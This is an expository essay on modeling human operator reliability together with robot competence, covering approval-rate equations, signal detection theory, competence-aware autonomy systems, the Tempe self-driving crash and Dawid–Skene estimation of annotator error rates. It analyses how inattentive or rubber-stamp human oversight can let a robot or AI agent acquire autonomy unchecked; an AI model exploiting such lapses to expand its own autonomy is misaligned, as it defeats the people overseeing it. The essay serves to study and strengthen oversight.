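# Modeling operator reliability jointly with robot competence

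## Why an operator's approval is ambiguous

A robot proposes actions, a human operator approves, rejects or overrides them, and the robot uses the record of answers to decide how independently it may act. The robot may be a campus delivery machine, a test car, or a software agent that asks before it runs a command. To use the record well, it has to estimate both how good its proposals are and how carefully the operator checks them. Frequent approval is ambiguous because we would expect it from a careful operator if the robot is good, but also from an operator who has stopped looking, almost regardless of how good the robot is.

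Designers let robots learn from these answers because they can rarely fix the right degree of independence in advance. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that is at first allowed to drive itself only on highways, by day and in clear weather. Such limits need adjusting once the system is in use, and early tests can also make it look more capable than it is. The operator's answers provide evidence for the adjustment without extra work, since the operator already gives them during normal supervision. But human attention is limited, and a robot that keeps asking about things it does well wastes it.

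Basich and colleagues work with four levels of autonomy, which they consider representative of a wide range of systems:

- No autonomy: a human carries out the action by hand.
- Verified autonomy: the robot asks first, and acts only if the operator approves.
- Supervised autonomy: the robot acts while a human watches, ready to take over.
- Unsupervised autonomy: the robot acts with no human involved.

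The level also determines what the robot can learn. The operator approves or rejects an action only when the robot asks first. Under supervision, the operator either overrides the robot or does nothing, and a robot acting alone gets no feedback from an operator. A robot promoted too early therefore loses feedback that might have shown that the promotion was a mistake.

### The approval rate

The problem can be stated with four probabilities. Robot competence, *c*, is the probability that an action the robot proposes is acceptable, regardless of whether the operator approves it. Two rates describe the operator, because someone who reliably approves good actions may still fail to stop bad ones. The correct-approval rate, *g*, is the probability that the operator approves an acceptable ("good") action, and the false-approval rate, *b*, is the probability that the operator approves an unacceptable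 ("bad") one. The approval rate, *q*, is the share of all proposed actions that the operator approves, and it is the only one of the four that can be calculated directly from the robot's log.

Suppose a robot makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are good. Its operator approves 90% of good actions and 30% of bad ones. That gives 72 approvals from the good proposals and 6 from the 20 bad ones, 78 in all. Written generally, approvals of good actions plus approvals of bad actions make up the approval rate:

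q = c·g + (1 − c)·b

Rearranging the same equation gives q = b + c·(g − b). The difference g − b is the operator's discrimination, or how much the answer depends on whether the action is acceptable. If the operator is perfect (g = 1, b = 0), the approval rate equals the robot's competence. If discrimination is zero, *c* drops out and the approval rate is *b* regardless of the robot's competence. A careless operator who approves nearly everything is close to this second case, because *g* and *b* are both high and nearly equal.

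A log showing 95% approval could mean that 95% of the robot's proposals are good and the operator judges every one correctly (c = 0.95, g = 1, b = 0). It could also mean that half the proposals are bad and the operator approves 95% of everything (c = 0.5, g = b = 0.95). Both give q = 0.95, so the logs look alike, with about 95 approvals and 5 rejections per hundred proposals. But in the first case no bad actions go ahead, while in the second between 47 and 48 go ahead per hundred proposals, and half the rejections are of good actions. Many other combinations fit the same 95%, and more approvals from the same operator provably cannot settle which is true.

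Suppose the poorly performing robot is now allowed to act without approval. Bad actions rise only from about 47.5 to 50 per hundred, because the operator was stopping almost none of them. In effect, the robot was already acting alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly says that when human sign-off on an AI agent's actions is pro forma, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its configuration or the company's policy states.

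Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's machine, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic thinks that most of these prompts are for safe, routine commands, but also that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the approval rate alone doesn't show how much each contributes. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, which shows that they are capable of saying no. But a plan is also harder to get right than a single command. Users may read plans more carefully, or the plans may be worse, or both.

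Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either run the agent with permission checks bypassed or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which turns one approval into standing permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because repetition may reflect fatigue. Participants also said that how closely they check varies with trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. If so, *g* and *b* are averages over these conditions rather than fixed properties of a person.

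### Random error, leniency and inattention

An operator can approve a bad action for different reasons, and a single false-approval rate combines them. Signal detection theory, a standard model in the psychology of perception, helps separate them. It assumes that an observer making a yes-or-no judgment forms an inexact impression of the evidence and answers yes if that impression passes a cutoff. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley) extends this model to people who watch for rare events by allowing for trials on which the observer only guesses.

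Random errors in approvals come from noise in the operator's impression of an action. The operator tries to judge it but sometimes mistakes a bad action for a good one, or the reverse. A lenient operator may see the action accurately but still approve too much, because their cutoff for approval is too low. An inattentive operator, whose mind is wandering or who is looking elsewhere, doesn't judge the action, so their response doesn't depend on it. *Sit still and pay attention* describes such lapses in perception tests the same way, as responses independent of what the observer was supposed to be judging.

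Some simple numbers show how easily these get confused. Let 90% of a robot's proposals be good.

An operator who errs at random on one action in five, whether the action is good or bad, has g = 0.8 and b = 0.2. The approval rate is then 74%, which makes the robot look worse than it is.

A lenient operator approves every good action and the half of the bad actions that are only slightly bad. Here g = 1, b = 0.5, and the approval rate is 95%.

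An inattentive operator judges half of the requests correctly and approves the other half without looking at them. Again, g = 1, b = 0.5, and the approval rate is 95%.

The lenient and the inattentive operator have the same error rate, and both make the robot look better than it is. But the lenient operator stops every serious mistake, while the inattentive one lets half of them through, so anyone deciding whether the robot may handle something dangerous would want to know which operator is on duty. They also need different remedies, because a stricter standard would help with leniency but not with an operator who isn't reading the requests.

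The discrimination g − b also depends on the operator's cutoff for approval, as well as on skill. Signal detection theory has a separate measure of skill, called sensitivity or d′. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* defines it as the difference between two transformed rates. For an operator, this would be d′ = z(g) − z(b), where *z* converts a probability into a distance on a bell curve, in standard deviations. An operator with g = 0.84 and b = 0.16 has a d′ of 2 and a discrimination of 0.68. If that operator relaxes the cutoff by one standard deviation, *g* rises to 0.98 and *b* to 0.50. Discrimination falls to 0.48, but d′ is still 2 because the operator's skill has not changed.

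Even in a laboratory, the failings are hard to tell apart using yes-or-no answers alone. Gyles and colleagues point out that such answers yield only two numbers, a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, too few to determine sensitivity, cutoff, lapses and guessing. They therefore vary how clear-cut the cases are and check where the mistakes occur. An attentive observer errs mostly on cases near the cutoff, whereas guesses are wrong equally often on easy and hard cases. But an experimenter knows the right answer on every trial, and the robot does not, so it has only one number, *q*, instead of two.

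The choice of model can also change the conclusion. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, 356 people watched pairs of small marks on a screen and reported the occasional pair that stood too far apart. As the session went on, they became less willing to report a pair, lapsed more often and, when guessing, more often guessed that there was nothing to report. Their ability to tell the pairs apart did not decline. An earlier study had found such a decline, but a reanalysis traced that finding to a misspecified model. Reporting a pair corresponds roughly to rejecting an action, so if the result carries over to approvals, all of these changes would raise the approval rate without any decline in the operator's ability to tell good actions from bad ones.

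### Silence under supervision

Once a robot moves from asking first to acting under supervision, the operator no longer says "yes", but either steps in or does nothing. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes how methods for learning from interventions usually treat the lack of an intervention as an endorsement, assuming that people step in only when the robot is about to make a mistake and that they can tell when it is. The approval-rate equation then applies unchanged, with "lets it pass" in place of "approves".

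If anything, silence is weaker evidence than explicit approval. If the operator has left the room, a robot that must ask first will wait for approval. Under supervision, an absent operator lets every action pass, good or bad, so g = b = 1.

Operators who are present and watching may also stay silent for reasons other than approval. *MILE* (2025) models the decision to intervene as depending on what the person expects the robot to do next. Someone who sees a robot arm moving fast toward a glass jar may leave it alone because they expect it to stop. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot halting or making no progress. One experienced participant deliberately gave the robot time to recover before intervening, so a robot that logged that silence as approval would have been wrong. The meaning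 of silence also depends on the person's habits and instructions. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) reports that some people who train a learning system reward its correct actions and ignore its errors, others mainly punish, and some give hardly any feedback. Experimenters have also changed the meaning of a trainer's silence from positive to negative by changing the instructions.

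An operator may fail to intervene because she is not watching, as happened in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. A modified Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car's software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds earlier but never recognized her as a pedestrian, and its design left such emergencies to the operator in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), found that the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down toward the phone, and looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to prevent the crash.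 About 19 minutes earlier, the car had sounded an alert that it was handing over control, and the operator had taken the wheel within three seconds. After she switched the automation back on, she did not intervene again until it was too late. Nothing in her record suggested that she was unreliable. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never received a reprimand, and had earned a reward for her overall performance. A camera faced her throughout, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had examined hers before the crash. Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars about five months earlier. A rule that treats the absence of an override as approval would count nearly all of the 19 minutes before the crash as approval of the car's driving.

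### Four ways to treat the operator's answers

Researchers have taken four main views of such feedback. The first accepts the human as the authority. In the competence-aware systems of Basich and colleagues, a system's competence is defined as the optimal level of autonomy given how the human actually responds. The second, a statistical tradition that *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) traces to Dawid and Skene's 1979 work, treats each answer as a noisy report of an unknown true answer and estimates each person's error rates together with the true answers. The third, represented by *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), treats feedback as a noisy, goal-guided choice from which the robot can infer what the person wants. The fourth gives the operator a separate model, with a leniency, a skill and a changing state, which the robot estimates alongside its own competence.

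## The view that competence is what the human authority allows

In a competence-aware system, the robot learns to predict the operator's approvals without judging whether they are right. It then chooses the level of autonomy at which it can finish its task most efficiently, given how the operator is likely to respond. Basich and colleagues introduced this design in 2020, with experiments on robot delivery and autonomous driving. In a longer journal version, *Competence-Aware Systems* (2022), Basich, Svegliato and colleagues report further driving simulations and some data from a real test car. They call the operator the "human authority". In the model, only limits that the designers fix in advance can override that person's answers.

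### What the robot models

The system combines a model of the task, a model of the levels of autonomy and a model of the human's feedback.

The *domain model* describes the task as a stochastic shortest path problem, in which actions have costs and uncertain outcomes and the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. A function T(s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state when the robot takes action *a* in state *s*. For example, when a parked truck blocks a self-driving car's lane, T gives the probabilities of what happens if the car stops and waits, edges out for a better view, or passes the truck in the oncoming lane. Designers supply T and the costs before deployment, and the robot does not revise them from experience.

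The *autonomy model* contains the autonomy profile, κ, which lists the levels of autonomy the robot may use for each action in each state. Some of its limits are permanent. The law might forbid the car to drive itself in a school zone, or an ethical rule might forbid it to hand control to a drowsy human. Other limits are tentative. At first the car might have to ask before edging out without a view of the road, and later learn to do so alone. The model also includes a penalty for using each level, such as the time the car spends waiting to reach a remote operator.

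The *feedback model* contains the feedback profile, λ, which gives the probability that the human approves, disapproves, overrides or doesn't respond. The robot estimates λ from past responses, treating each one as a labeled example. The probabilities can depend on the level the robot used just before, since a human who is already supervising may be less likely to override. The feedback model also covers the cost of the human's help and what is likely to happen when the human takes over.

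λ(approval) is *q* in the approval-rate equation, estimated separately for each action and state. The feedback model has no entries for *g* and *b*.

When the robot plans ahead, it predicts the outcome of an action differently at each level:

- No autonomy: the outcome depends on how the human does the task.
- Verified autonomy: with probability λ(approval), the action goes ahead and T gives the outcome. With probability λ(disapproval), the robot stays in the same state.
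- Supervised autonomy: with probability λ(no feedback), T gives the outcome. With probability λ(override), the human takes over and determines it.
- Unsupervised autonomy: T gives the outcome. The journal version leaves room for an override here too, but expects few or none.

Level competence, χ(s, a), is the level of autonomy *l* that would minimize the total expected cost, Q(s, a, l; λ_H), if the robot knew the human's true response probabilities, λ_H. Q adds up the expected costs of the robot's actions, its levels of autonomy and the human's help until the robot reaches the goal. Level competence is usually the highest level that the human allows, but a human who distrusts the robot may interrupt it so often at a high level that a lower one has a lower expected cost.

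In one of the journal version's simulated driving tasks, for example, driving by hand costs the human 10 units, answering a request costs 2, supervising costs 1, and letting the car drive alone costs nothing. An override costs another 10. Each attempt to overtake an obstruction costs 1, and on a single-lane road only 20% of attempts succeed. The simulated human prefers to overtake by hand there and overrides the car. A supervised attempt therefore costs 1 + 1 + 10 = 12 units, against 1 + 10 = 11 if the human does it from the start, so the car should leave this maneuver to the human. But letting the car overtake alone appears to cost less than either. If a failed attempt just leaves the car behind the obstruction, it needs five attempts on average, for a total cost of 5. The costs would therefore not stop the car from attempting the maneuver alone, so κ has to.

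### Asking for more autonomy

The robot can widen κ through *gated exploration*. It occasionally considers a level next to one it may already use, favoring levels with low expected cost. If κ does not yet include the level, the robot asks the human and adds it only if the human agrees. For example, a car whose driver rarely overrides it in daylight with clear visibility and sparse traffic might ask to drive unsupervised in those conditions.

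Basich and colleagues assume that, for each action and state, the human has a fixed set of levels they would allow, κ_H. They call a system *level-safe* if κ never includes a level outside that set. A robot that starts level-safe and always asks before trying a new level will stay level-safe, because every level in κ was either there at the start or approved by the human. This guarantees that the robot stays within the human's limits, but not that those limits are well chosen.

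In the journal version's simulations, no real or simulated human answered such a request. Instead, the program treated a low likelihood that the human would override the car as consent to unsupervised driving. The cutoff was 15% in the navigation task and 5% for passing an obstacle, which is more dangerous. Permission in these experiments therefore came from the same record of responses as the rest of the feedback model, so it was not a separate check on the robot.

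### Assumptions about the human, and what follows from them

The theory assumes a single human authority whose responses to a given action in a given state follow a stationary distribution, meaning that the probabilities do not change over time. It also assumes that this person usually responds to the same situation in the same way.

The two papers use ε for consistency in opposite ways. In the 2020 conference paper, ε is a small bound on disagreement, so ε = 0.05 describes someone who gives their usual response at least 95% of the time. In the journal version, ε is the minimum probability of the usual response, so the same person is 0.95-consistent. The figures below follow the journal version, where higher means more consistent.

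The journal version calls the operator's usual response the "ground truth", but the term describes only how this operator responds. The usual response may not be correct, because an operator can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong every time.

Under these assumptions, Basich and colleagues prove that the system converges to *level-optimality*, which means that it uses its level competence in every state. The proof goes roughly like this:

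1. Each response is an independent draw from the human's fixed distribution. If every action in every state keeps coming up, the law of large numbers brings the robot's estimate of λ to the true λ_H.
2. As the estimate settles, another response becomes less likely to change which level looks cheapest. The expected value of more feedback approaches zero.
3. Once that value falls below a small threshold everywhere, the robot stops exploring and uses the cheapest level in κ.
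4. This is the right level if κ includes it by then. The proof therefore requires a chain of neighboring levels, all acceptable to the human, that leads from the starting κ to the robot's level competence. Gated exploration can then get there one permission at a time.

No step depends on whether the approved actions turn out well.

### How quickly a simulated robot learns

For the journal version, Basich and colleagues simulated a car driving between random points on a map of Amherst, Massachusetts. They tried operators with consistencies of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and a fourth who started at 0.6 and improved by 0.1 with every trip. The car reached 100% level-optimality over all reachable states with all four. The 0.8-consistent operator had to give about twice as many signals as the others. The operator who improved did about as well as those with a fixed consistency of 0.9 or 1.0, so a few early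 mistakes did little harm.

On one fixed route, the car needed fewer than 40 signals to bring its costs well below those of a comparison car that always drove under supervision. The comparison car needed feedback at a constant rate, while the competence-aware car needed less and less. The competence-aware car also changed its routes to avoid places with many pedestrians, blocked views or single-lane roads, where it would have needed a lot of help. In a second task, passing an obstacle through the oncoming lane, the car took slightly more than 100 signals to become level-optimal in the states it could reach. All of these signals were overrides, because asking for approval from second to second would be impractical or even dangerous.

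These are good results for learning what an operator wants, but the simulated operators all followed sensible rules. For example, they objected when a blocked view, a pedestrian and other vehicles made an intersection hard to judge. They departed from these rules only at random, and none was consistently lenient or inattentive. The experiments also scored the car on whether it chose the right level for its operator's rules, so a car that had perfectly learned bad rules would get a perfect score.

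### When the operator's answers look random

A real operator's rules are not known in advance. Basich and colleagues collected overrides from two safety drivers in a prototype self-driving car, counting any braking or accelerating by the driver as an override. For each driver, they calculated how strongly each of three types of override correlated with each of 11 features in the car's model. The two drivers differed a lot. For one feature and override type, the correlation was +0.27 for one driver and −0.20 for the other. Most correlations were weak, with only two of the 66 stronger than 0.4 in either direction. Basich and colleagues conclude that no single feedback model fits everyone, and that even experts have trouble listing in advance everything that operators respond to.

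Both conclusions seem reasonable, but correlations like these could have other causes. A driver who often misses problems, or overrides out of nervousness, will also produce overrides that the car's features explain poorly. The correlations can't show whether a driver is responding to something the car doesn't model or just responding erratically.

*Iterative state space refinement*, the method Basich and colleagues built for such cases, assumes the former. They were motivated partly by a limit of their theorem. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* that convergence "says nothing about the quality" of the competence the system reaches. Suppose a delivery robot judges a crosswalk only by the number of vehicles nearby, while its operator also considers visibility, the time of day and the weather. The operator's answers then look inconsistent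 to the robot, which may settle at a low level of autonomy even at crosswalks it could handle.

The method looks for situations the robot has met often enough but where it still cannot confidently predict the operator's response. It searches the sensor data that the robot's planner ignores for the features most closely associated with the responses. It then retrains the feedback profile with each candidate feature and tests the result on responses held back from training. If the best candidate improves the predictions enough, the robot adds that feature to its model. For example, an operator might approve opening closed doors half the time and disapprove the other half. Once the robot accounts for door size, it might find that the operator approves opening every light door and rejects opening every heavy one.

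In *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues tested this on a simulated campus over 200 episodes, with an operator whose consistency was 0.95. They added decoys, such as a building where the color of each door matched its size. The robot still found the four features it needed: door size, whether a door could be pushed open, visibility at crosswalks, and time of day, a proxy for pedestrian traffic, which the robot could not measure. It reached roughly 100% level-optimality across all states. A standard competence-aware robot barely improved from its starting level of about 93%, which was that high because most places had no obstacles.

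However, the method needs varied experience. In the earlier version of the experiment, the robot made the same trip every time, so it crossed only one crosswalk and never found the missing crosswalk feature.

They also tried the method on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that could get through push doors but not pull doors. The robot first took the shortest route, which required a human to open a pull door. After adding door type to its model, it used a push door but then tried another pull door nearby, since it could not yet tell whether the operator objected to all pull doors or only to the first one. When the operator disapproved again, it took a longer route with only push doors. In this case, the robot learned about a real limit on its abilities from the operator's feedback.

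But the method searches for whatever explains the operator's answers, which may have nothing to do with the robot. One simulated driver in the journal version, called "Conscientious", takes over out of social pressure when another vehicle is waiting behind, even if the car is behaving safely. The car drives just as well with someone behind it, but its level competence falls. The opposite could also happen. If an operator checks less carefully late in the day, the time of day will help to predict approvals, and the robot could learn to operate with more autonomy in the evening.

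### Why defer to the operator at all?

People can see risks that the robot has no way to represent. Its sensors may be unable to detect black ice on a sidewalk, or a nearby obstacle in dense fog. An operator who knows about the ice can refuse to let the robot cross, and the robot can learn to comply with that refusal without any concept of ice. Basich and colleagues count this as an advantage of their design, because the robot needs to learn only where its limits are, not why. The design also lets operators act on considerations that have little to do with technical success, such as comfort or courtesy. The Conscientious driver, for example, may have good reasons not to keep other people waiting.

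Basich and colleagues also want to avoid arbitrary capability thresholds, so their definition compares costs instead. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes the alternative of granting a robot autonomy in line with its own capabilities. Someone then has to decide how capable the robot must be, and a cutoff of 95% may be no easier to defend than one of 99%. Basich and colleagues compare the robot to a competent worker, who knows when to work alone, when to ask for help and what kind of help to ask for.

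This mostly moves the arbitrary choice to the costs, which someone still has to set. If driving by hand cost 3 units instead of 10, the car in the overtaking example would leave the maneuver to the human even with permission to go alone, since the cost by hand would be 4 instead of 11. A threshold also returns in the simulations, where an override likelihood below 15% counts as consent. If a careful operator overrides the car one time in ten at a certain kind of intersection because of a danger the car can't detect, that cutoff would let the car go through alone even when the danger is present.

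Still, if the operator is careful and knows the robot well, deferring to them seems sensible, because their approvals carry knowledge the robot could not easily get otherwise.

### An operator who approves everything

Now suppose the operator approves every request, never overrides the robot and agrees to every promotion. Then g = b = 1 in the approval-rate equation.

This operator meets the theorem's assumptions about the human better than most real people would. The operator is the only authority and approves with probability 1 in every case, so the responses are perfectly consistent and their distribution is stationary.

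The robot's estimate of λ(approval) therefore approaches 1, and its estimate of λ(override) approaches 0. With these values, the prediction rules for verified, supervised and unsupervised autonomy all reduce to T, so the robot predicts the same outcomes at all three levels. The levels then differ only in cost, which is lowest for unsupervised autonomy in the driving simulation.

Gated exploration does not help, because the operator agrees whenever the robot asks for a higher level. The simulations' stand-in for permission would also allow the higher level, since an override likelihood of zero is below either cutoff. Because κ_H includes every level, the robot remains level-safe whatever it does. Iterative state space refinement never starts, because there are no puzzling answers to explain.

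If the theorem's remaining conditions hold, the robot then converges to level-optimality. The proof is sound, and the robot does use the optimal level given how this human responds. But this is true whether *c* is 0.99 or 0.5, so two robots with the same domain model, one good and one poor, would get identical feedback from this operator and end up with the same autonomy.

The overtaking example shows how much can depend on the operator. With the original simulated human, the car leaves single-lane overtaking to the human. With an operator who approves everything, the expected cost is 11 if the human overtakes, 10 if the car does so under supervision (five attempts at 2 units each) and 5 if it does so unsupervised. The car's level competence therefore moves from no autonomy to unsupervised autonomy, although 80% of its attempts still fail.

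Basich and colleagues prove a result about the opposite kind of operator, one who refuses everything. If the robot can act only with approval, it never leaves its starting state, and no plan can reach the goal. Adding a level at which the human does the work by hand solves that problem. An operator who refuses everything is easy to notice because the work stops, but when an operator approves everything, the work continues and the robot's costs appear to fall.

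### What the rest of the model can catch

Basich and colleagues reasonably reply that the system has protections besides the operator's answers. The domain model represents technical failure. In the obstacle-passing task, it gives a crash a very high cost, which favors waiting when the car can see an oncoming vehicle, even if the operator would approve of going. The autonomy profile also contains hard limits that the operator's approval does not lift, such as a legal ban on self-driving in a school zone. Finally, Basich and colleagues recommend starting with a stricter κ wherever failure would have serious consequences, such as around pedestrians, in poor visibility or at large intersections.

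The paper presents level competence as a measure of the human and the robot together, not of the robot alone, and describes the system as "only as competent as the human authority believes it to be". Its example is a human who underestimates the robot and so lowers its competence. An operator who approves everything raises it in the same way. It would be unfair to say that the theorem fails in this case, because it makes no claim about *c*.

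This reply works for dangers that the designers anticipated, but the best argument for deferring to the operator was about dangers they did not. Black ice that the robot cannot detect is missing from T, and κ has no rule about it unless someone thought to add one. The operator is then the only protection left, as in the Tempe crash, and an operator who approves everything provides no protection.

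One assumption behind iterative state space refinement is that the human understands the robot well enough to stop any action it cannot perform successfully. This means that *b* is zero for such actions. If the operator also approves nearly all good actions, then *q* is close to *c*, and approvals do measure the robot's competence. The assumption therefore rules out a careless operator. Basich and colleagues defend it by noting that training, standard criteria for feedback and expert knowledge can improve an operator's understanding. These would help someone who misjudges the robot, but they may do little for someone who knows the robot well and isn't paying attention.

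They also assume that T is accurate enough wherever the human would allow the robot to act autonomously. A strict operator might allow this only in a few easy situations, which designers can model well, but if an operator allows everything, T has to be accurate everywhere. So a careless operator removes the protection of human limits on autonomy and also requires T to be accurate in more situations.

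The system also has no good way to detect the mistake later. The robot updates its predictions of the human's responses, but it does not revise T when an approved action goes badly. Gated exploration can add levels to κ but cannot remove them. The robot can still choose a lower level if the operator starts to object, but an operator who never objects will not prompt the robot to do so.

Basich and colleagues acknowledge that operators may not understand the robot well enough. They suggest a new feedback signal that a human who lacks knowledge or confidence could send to prompt the robot to gather more information before acting. This signal would be useful when an operator has looked at a request and is unsure what to do, but an operator who approves without looking would have no reason to send it. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (2023), Basich's dissertation, extends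 the system to several operators whose states can change.

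## The view that agreement among operators reveals who is reliable

A competence-aware robot has one human authority and no way to check that person's answers. If several operators judge the same actions, the robot can compare their answers. Two operators who reject the same actions more often than chance are probably responding to something about the actions, while an operator whose answers are unrelated to anyone else's probably isn't. The robot can learn this without being told which actions were acceptable.

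### The Dawid–Skene model

The idea comes from medicine, where many entries in a patient's record contain errors and nobody knows the right answer. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. In the data set associated with the paper, five anaesthetists used a standard form to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them rated every form three times, several weeks apart.

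The model assumes that each patient belongs to one true category, which nobody observes. Each anaesthetist has a *confusion matrix*, a table of how likely they are to give each answer for each true category. For a robot's actions, the true categories are "good" and "bad", and each operator's table has four entries:

| | Operator approves | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good action | g | 1 − g |
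| Bad action | b | 1 − b |

These are the correct-approval and false-approval rates from before, with a separate pair for each operator. The share of good actions is the robot's competence, *c*.

The model also assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that once we know whether an action is good or bad, one operator's answer doesn't help predict another's. Operators can still agree very often, because they are all responding to whether the action is good. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, call this assumption debatable but consider the model very useful in practice. The assumption would fail, for example, if operators all missed the same kind of hazard.

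Under these assumptions, we can write down how likely any set of votes is. For action *i*, let Gᵢ be the probability of the votes it received if it is good. This is a product with one factor per operator: *g* for each who approved and 1 − *g* for each who rejected. Let Bᵢ be the same product for a bad action, using *b* and 1 − *b*. The likelihood of the whole log is then the product over all actions of

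c·Gᵢ + (1 − c)·Bᵢ

With a single operator who approves, this expression is just the approval-rate equation.

### Estimating the actions and the operators together

The robot could count each operator's mistakes if it had a record of which actions were good, and it could work out which actions were probably good if it had each operator's error rate. It has neither, so Dawid and Skene use the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the correct actions and estimating the error rates. They describe it as a "slow but sure" way to find the most likely error rates.

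Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, give the version for two categories. They start from the votes themselves, so an action that two of three operators approve starts with a probability of 2/3 of being good. In terms of approvals, the algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. **Expectation step.** Using the current error rates, compute the probability that each action is good: μᵢ = c·Gᵢ / (c·Gᵢ + (1 − c)·Bᵢ).
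2. **Maximization step.** Re-estimate the rates, counting each action as partly good and partly bad. An operator's new *g* is the sum of μᵢ over the actions they approved, divided by the sum over all actions they judged. The new *b* is the same ratio with 1 − μᵢ in place of μᵢ. The new *c* is the average of μᵢ over all actions.

The likelihood rises with each round until it levels off. That point may be only a local maximum, so Raykar and colleagues suggest running the algorithm from several starting points.

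### An example with three operators

Suppose 80% of a robot's proposals are good (c = 0.8), and three operators judge each one. Operator A is careful, with g = 0.95 and b = 0.10. Operator B is somewhat less careful, with g = 0.90 and b = 0.20. Operator C approves 97% of proposals, good or bad, so g = b = 0.97.

A and C approve an action and B rejects it. The probability that the action is good and gets these votes is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.97 = 0.0737. The probability that it is bad and gets the same votes is 0.2 × 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.97 = 0.0155. Given these votes, the probability that the action is good is therefore 0.0737 / (0.0737 + 0.0155), or about 0.83.

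The factor 0.97 appears in both products, so it cancels. This is easier to see in terms of odds. Before any votes, the odds that an action is good are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. Each vote multiplies them by the probability of that vote for a good action divided by its probability for a bad one:

| Operator | Approval multiplies the odds by | Rejection multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 | 1/18 |
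| B | 4.5 | 1/8 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

If A and B reject an action and C approves it, the odds that the action is good are 4 × 1/18 × 1/8 × 1, or 1 to 36, a probability of about 0.03. If A rejects it and B and C approve, the odds are 4 × 1/18 × 4.5 × 1 = 1, a probability of 0.5. A majority vote would still approve the action in the second case.

C does more damage in a majority vote than it may seem. If C approves everything, a rule that was meant to require two approvals out of three requires only one from the other two operators.

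Now suppose the three operators have judged 100 actions, and C approved all of them. The expectation step, with the rates above, gives:

| A and B's votes | Actions | Probability that each is good | Expected number of good actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 60 | 0.994 | 59.7 |
| A approves, B rejects | 20 | 0.826 | 16.5 |
| A rejects, B approves | 5 | 0.500 | 2.5 |
| Both reject | 15 | 0.027 | 0.4 |
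| Total | 100 | | 79.1 |

A approved 80 actions, of which we expect 76.2 to be good and 3.8 to be bad. We expect 79.1 good actions and 20.9 bad ones in total, so A's new correct-approval rate is 76.2 / 79.1 = 0.96, and A's new false-approval rate is 3.8 / 20.9 = 0.18. The same arithmetic gives B rates of 0.79 and 0.14, and C rates of 1 and 1. The new estimate of the robot's competence is 0.79.

B now looks stricter than before, because B rejected 20 actions that A approved and the algorithm counts most of them as good. It counts them as good because it started by giving A's votes more weight, and B may have been right about them. C's answers can't show whether A or B was right, which leaves two informative operators, too few to determine all the rates from votes alone.

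These votes still contain useful evidence. A rejected 20 actions and B rejected 35. If their answers were unrelated, we would expect about 7 of those rejections to overlap, but 15 did, so something about those 15 actions made both operators object.

### Scoring operators who add no information

Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, turn the cancellation of C's vote into a score. They call someone a spammer if their answer doesn't depend on the true label, whether because they don't look, don't understand the task or are a bot. Their score for each person, in the notation used here, is

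S = (g − b)²

This is the square of an operator's discrimination, so a perfect operator scores 1. A scores 0.72, B scores 0.49 and C scores 0. Because of the square, an operator who reliably gives the wrong answer also scores high, and is useful because the model can reverse their votes.

Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't change with the robot's competence. Suppose the robot improves until 95% of its proposals are good. C, who still approves 97% of everything, is now right 92% of the time, while B, who actually judges the actions, is right less than 90% of the time. A company that ranked its operators by accuracy would prefer C, and C's lead would grow as the robot improved. Ranking them by the score avoids this mistake.

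However, we can't tell from the score why an operator misses bad actions. The lenient operator and the inattentive operator in the earlier example both have g = 1 and b = 0.5, so both score 0.25.

Operators can also score low because they hold an honest minority opinion. *Balancing Quality and Variation* finds that filtering people out with methods of this kind can discard such opinions. The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each action has one true label, which is reasonable for judging whether the robot will hit a wall, but less so for judging whether it should make a driver behind it wait. The model would rate an operator with unusual but defensible standards of courtesy as unreliable, because it measures reliability against labels inferred from everyone's votes.

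### Learning where the robot is competent

The original model has a single *c* for all actions, but a robot may be good at open doors and bad at crosswalks. Raykar and colleagues replace the single number with a classifier, which predicts the true label from features of each case. For a robot, this would make competence a function of the situation:

c(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

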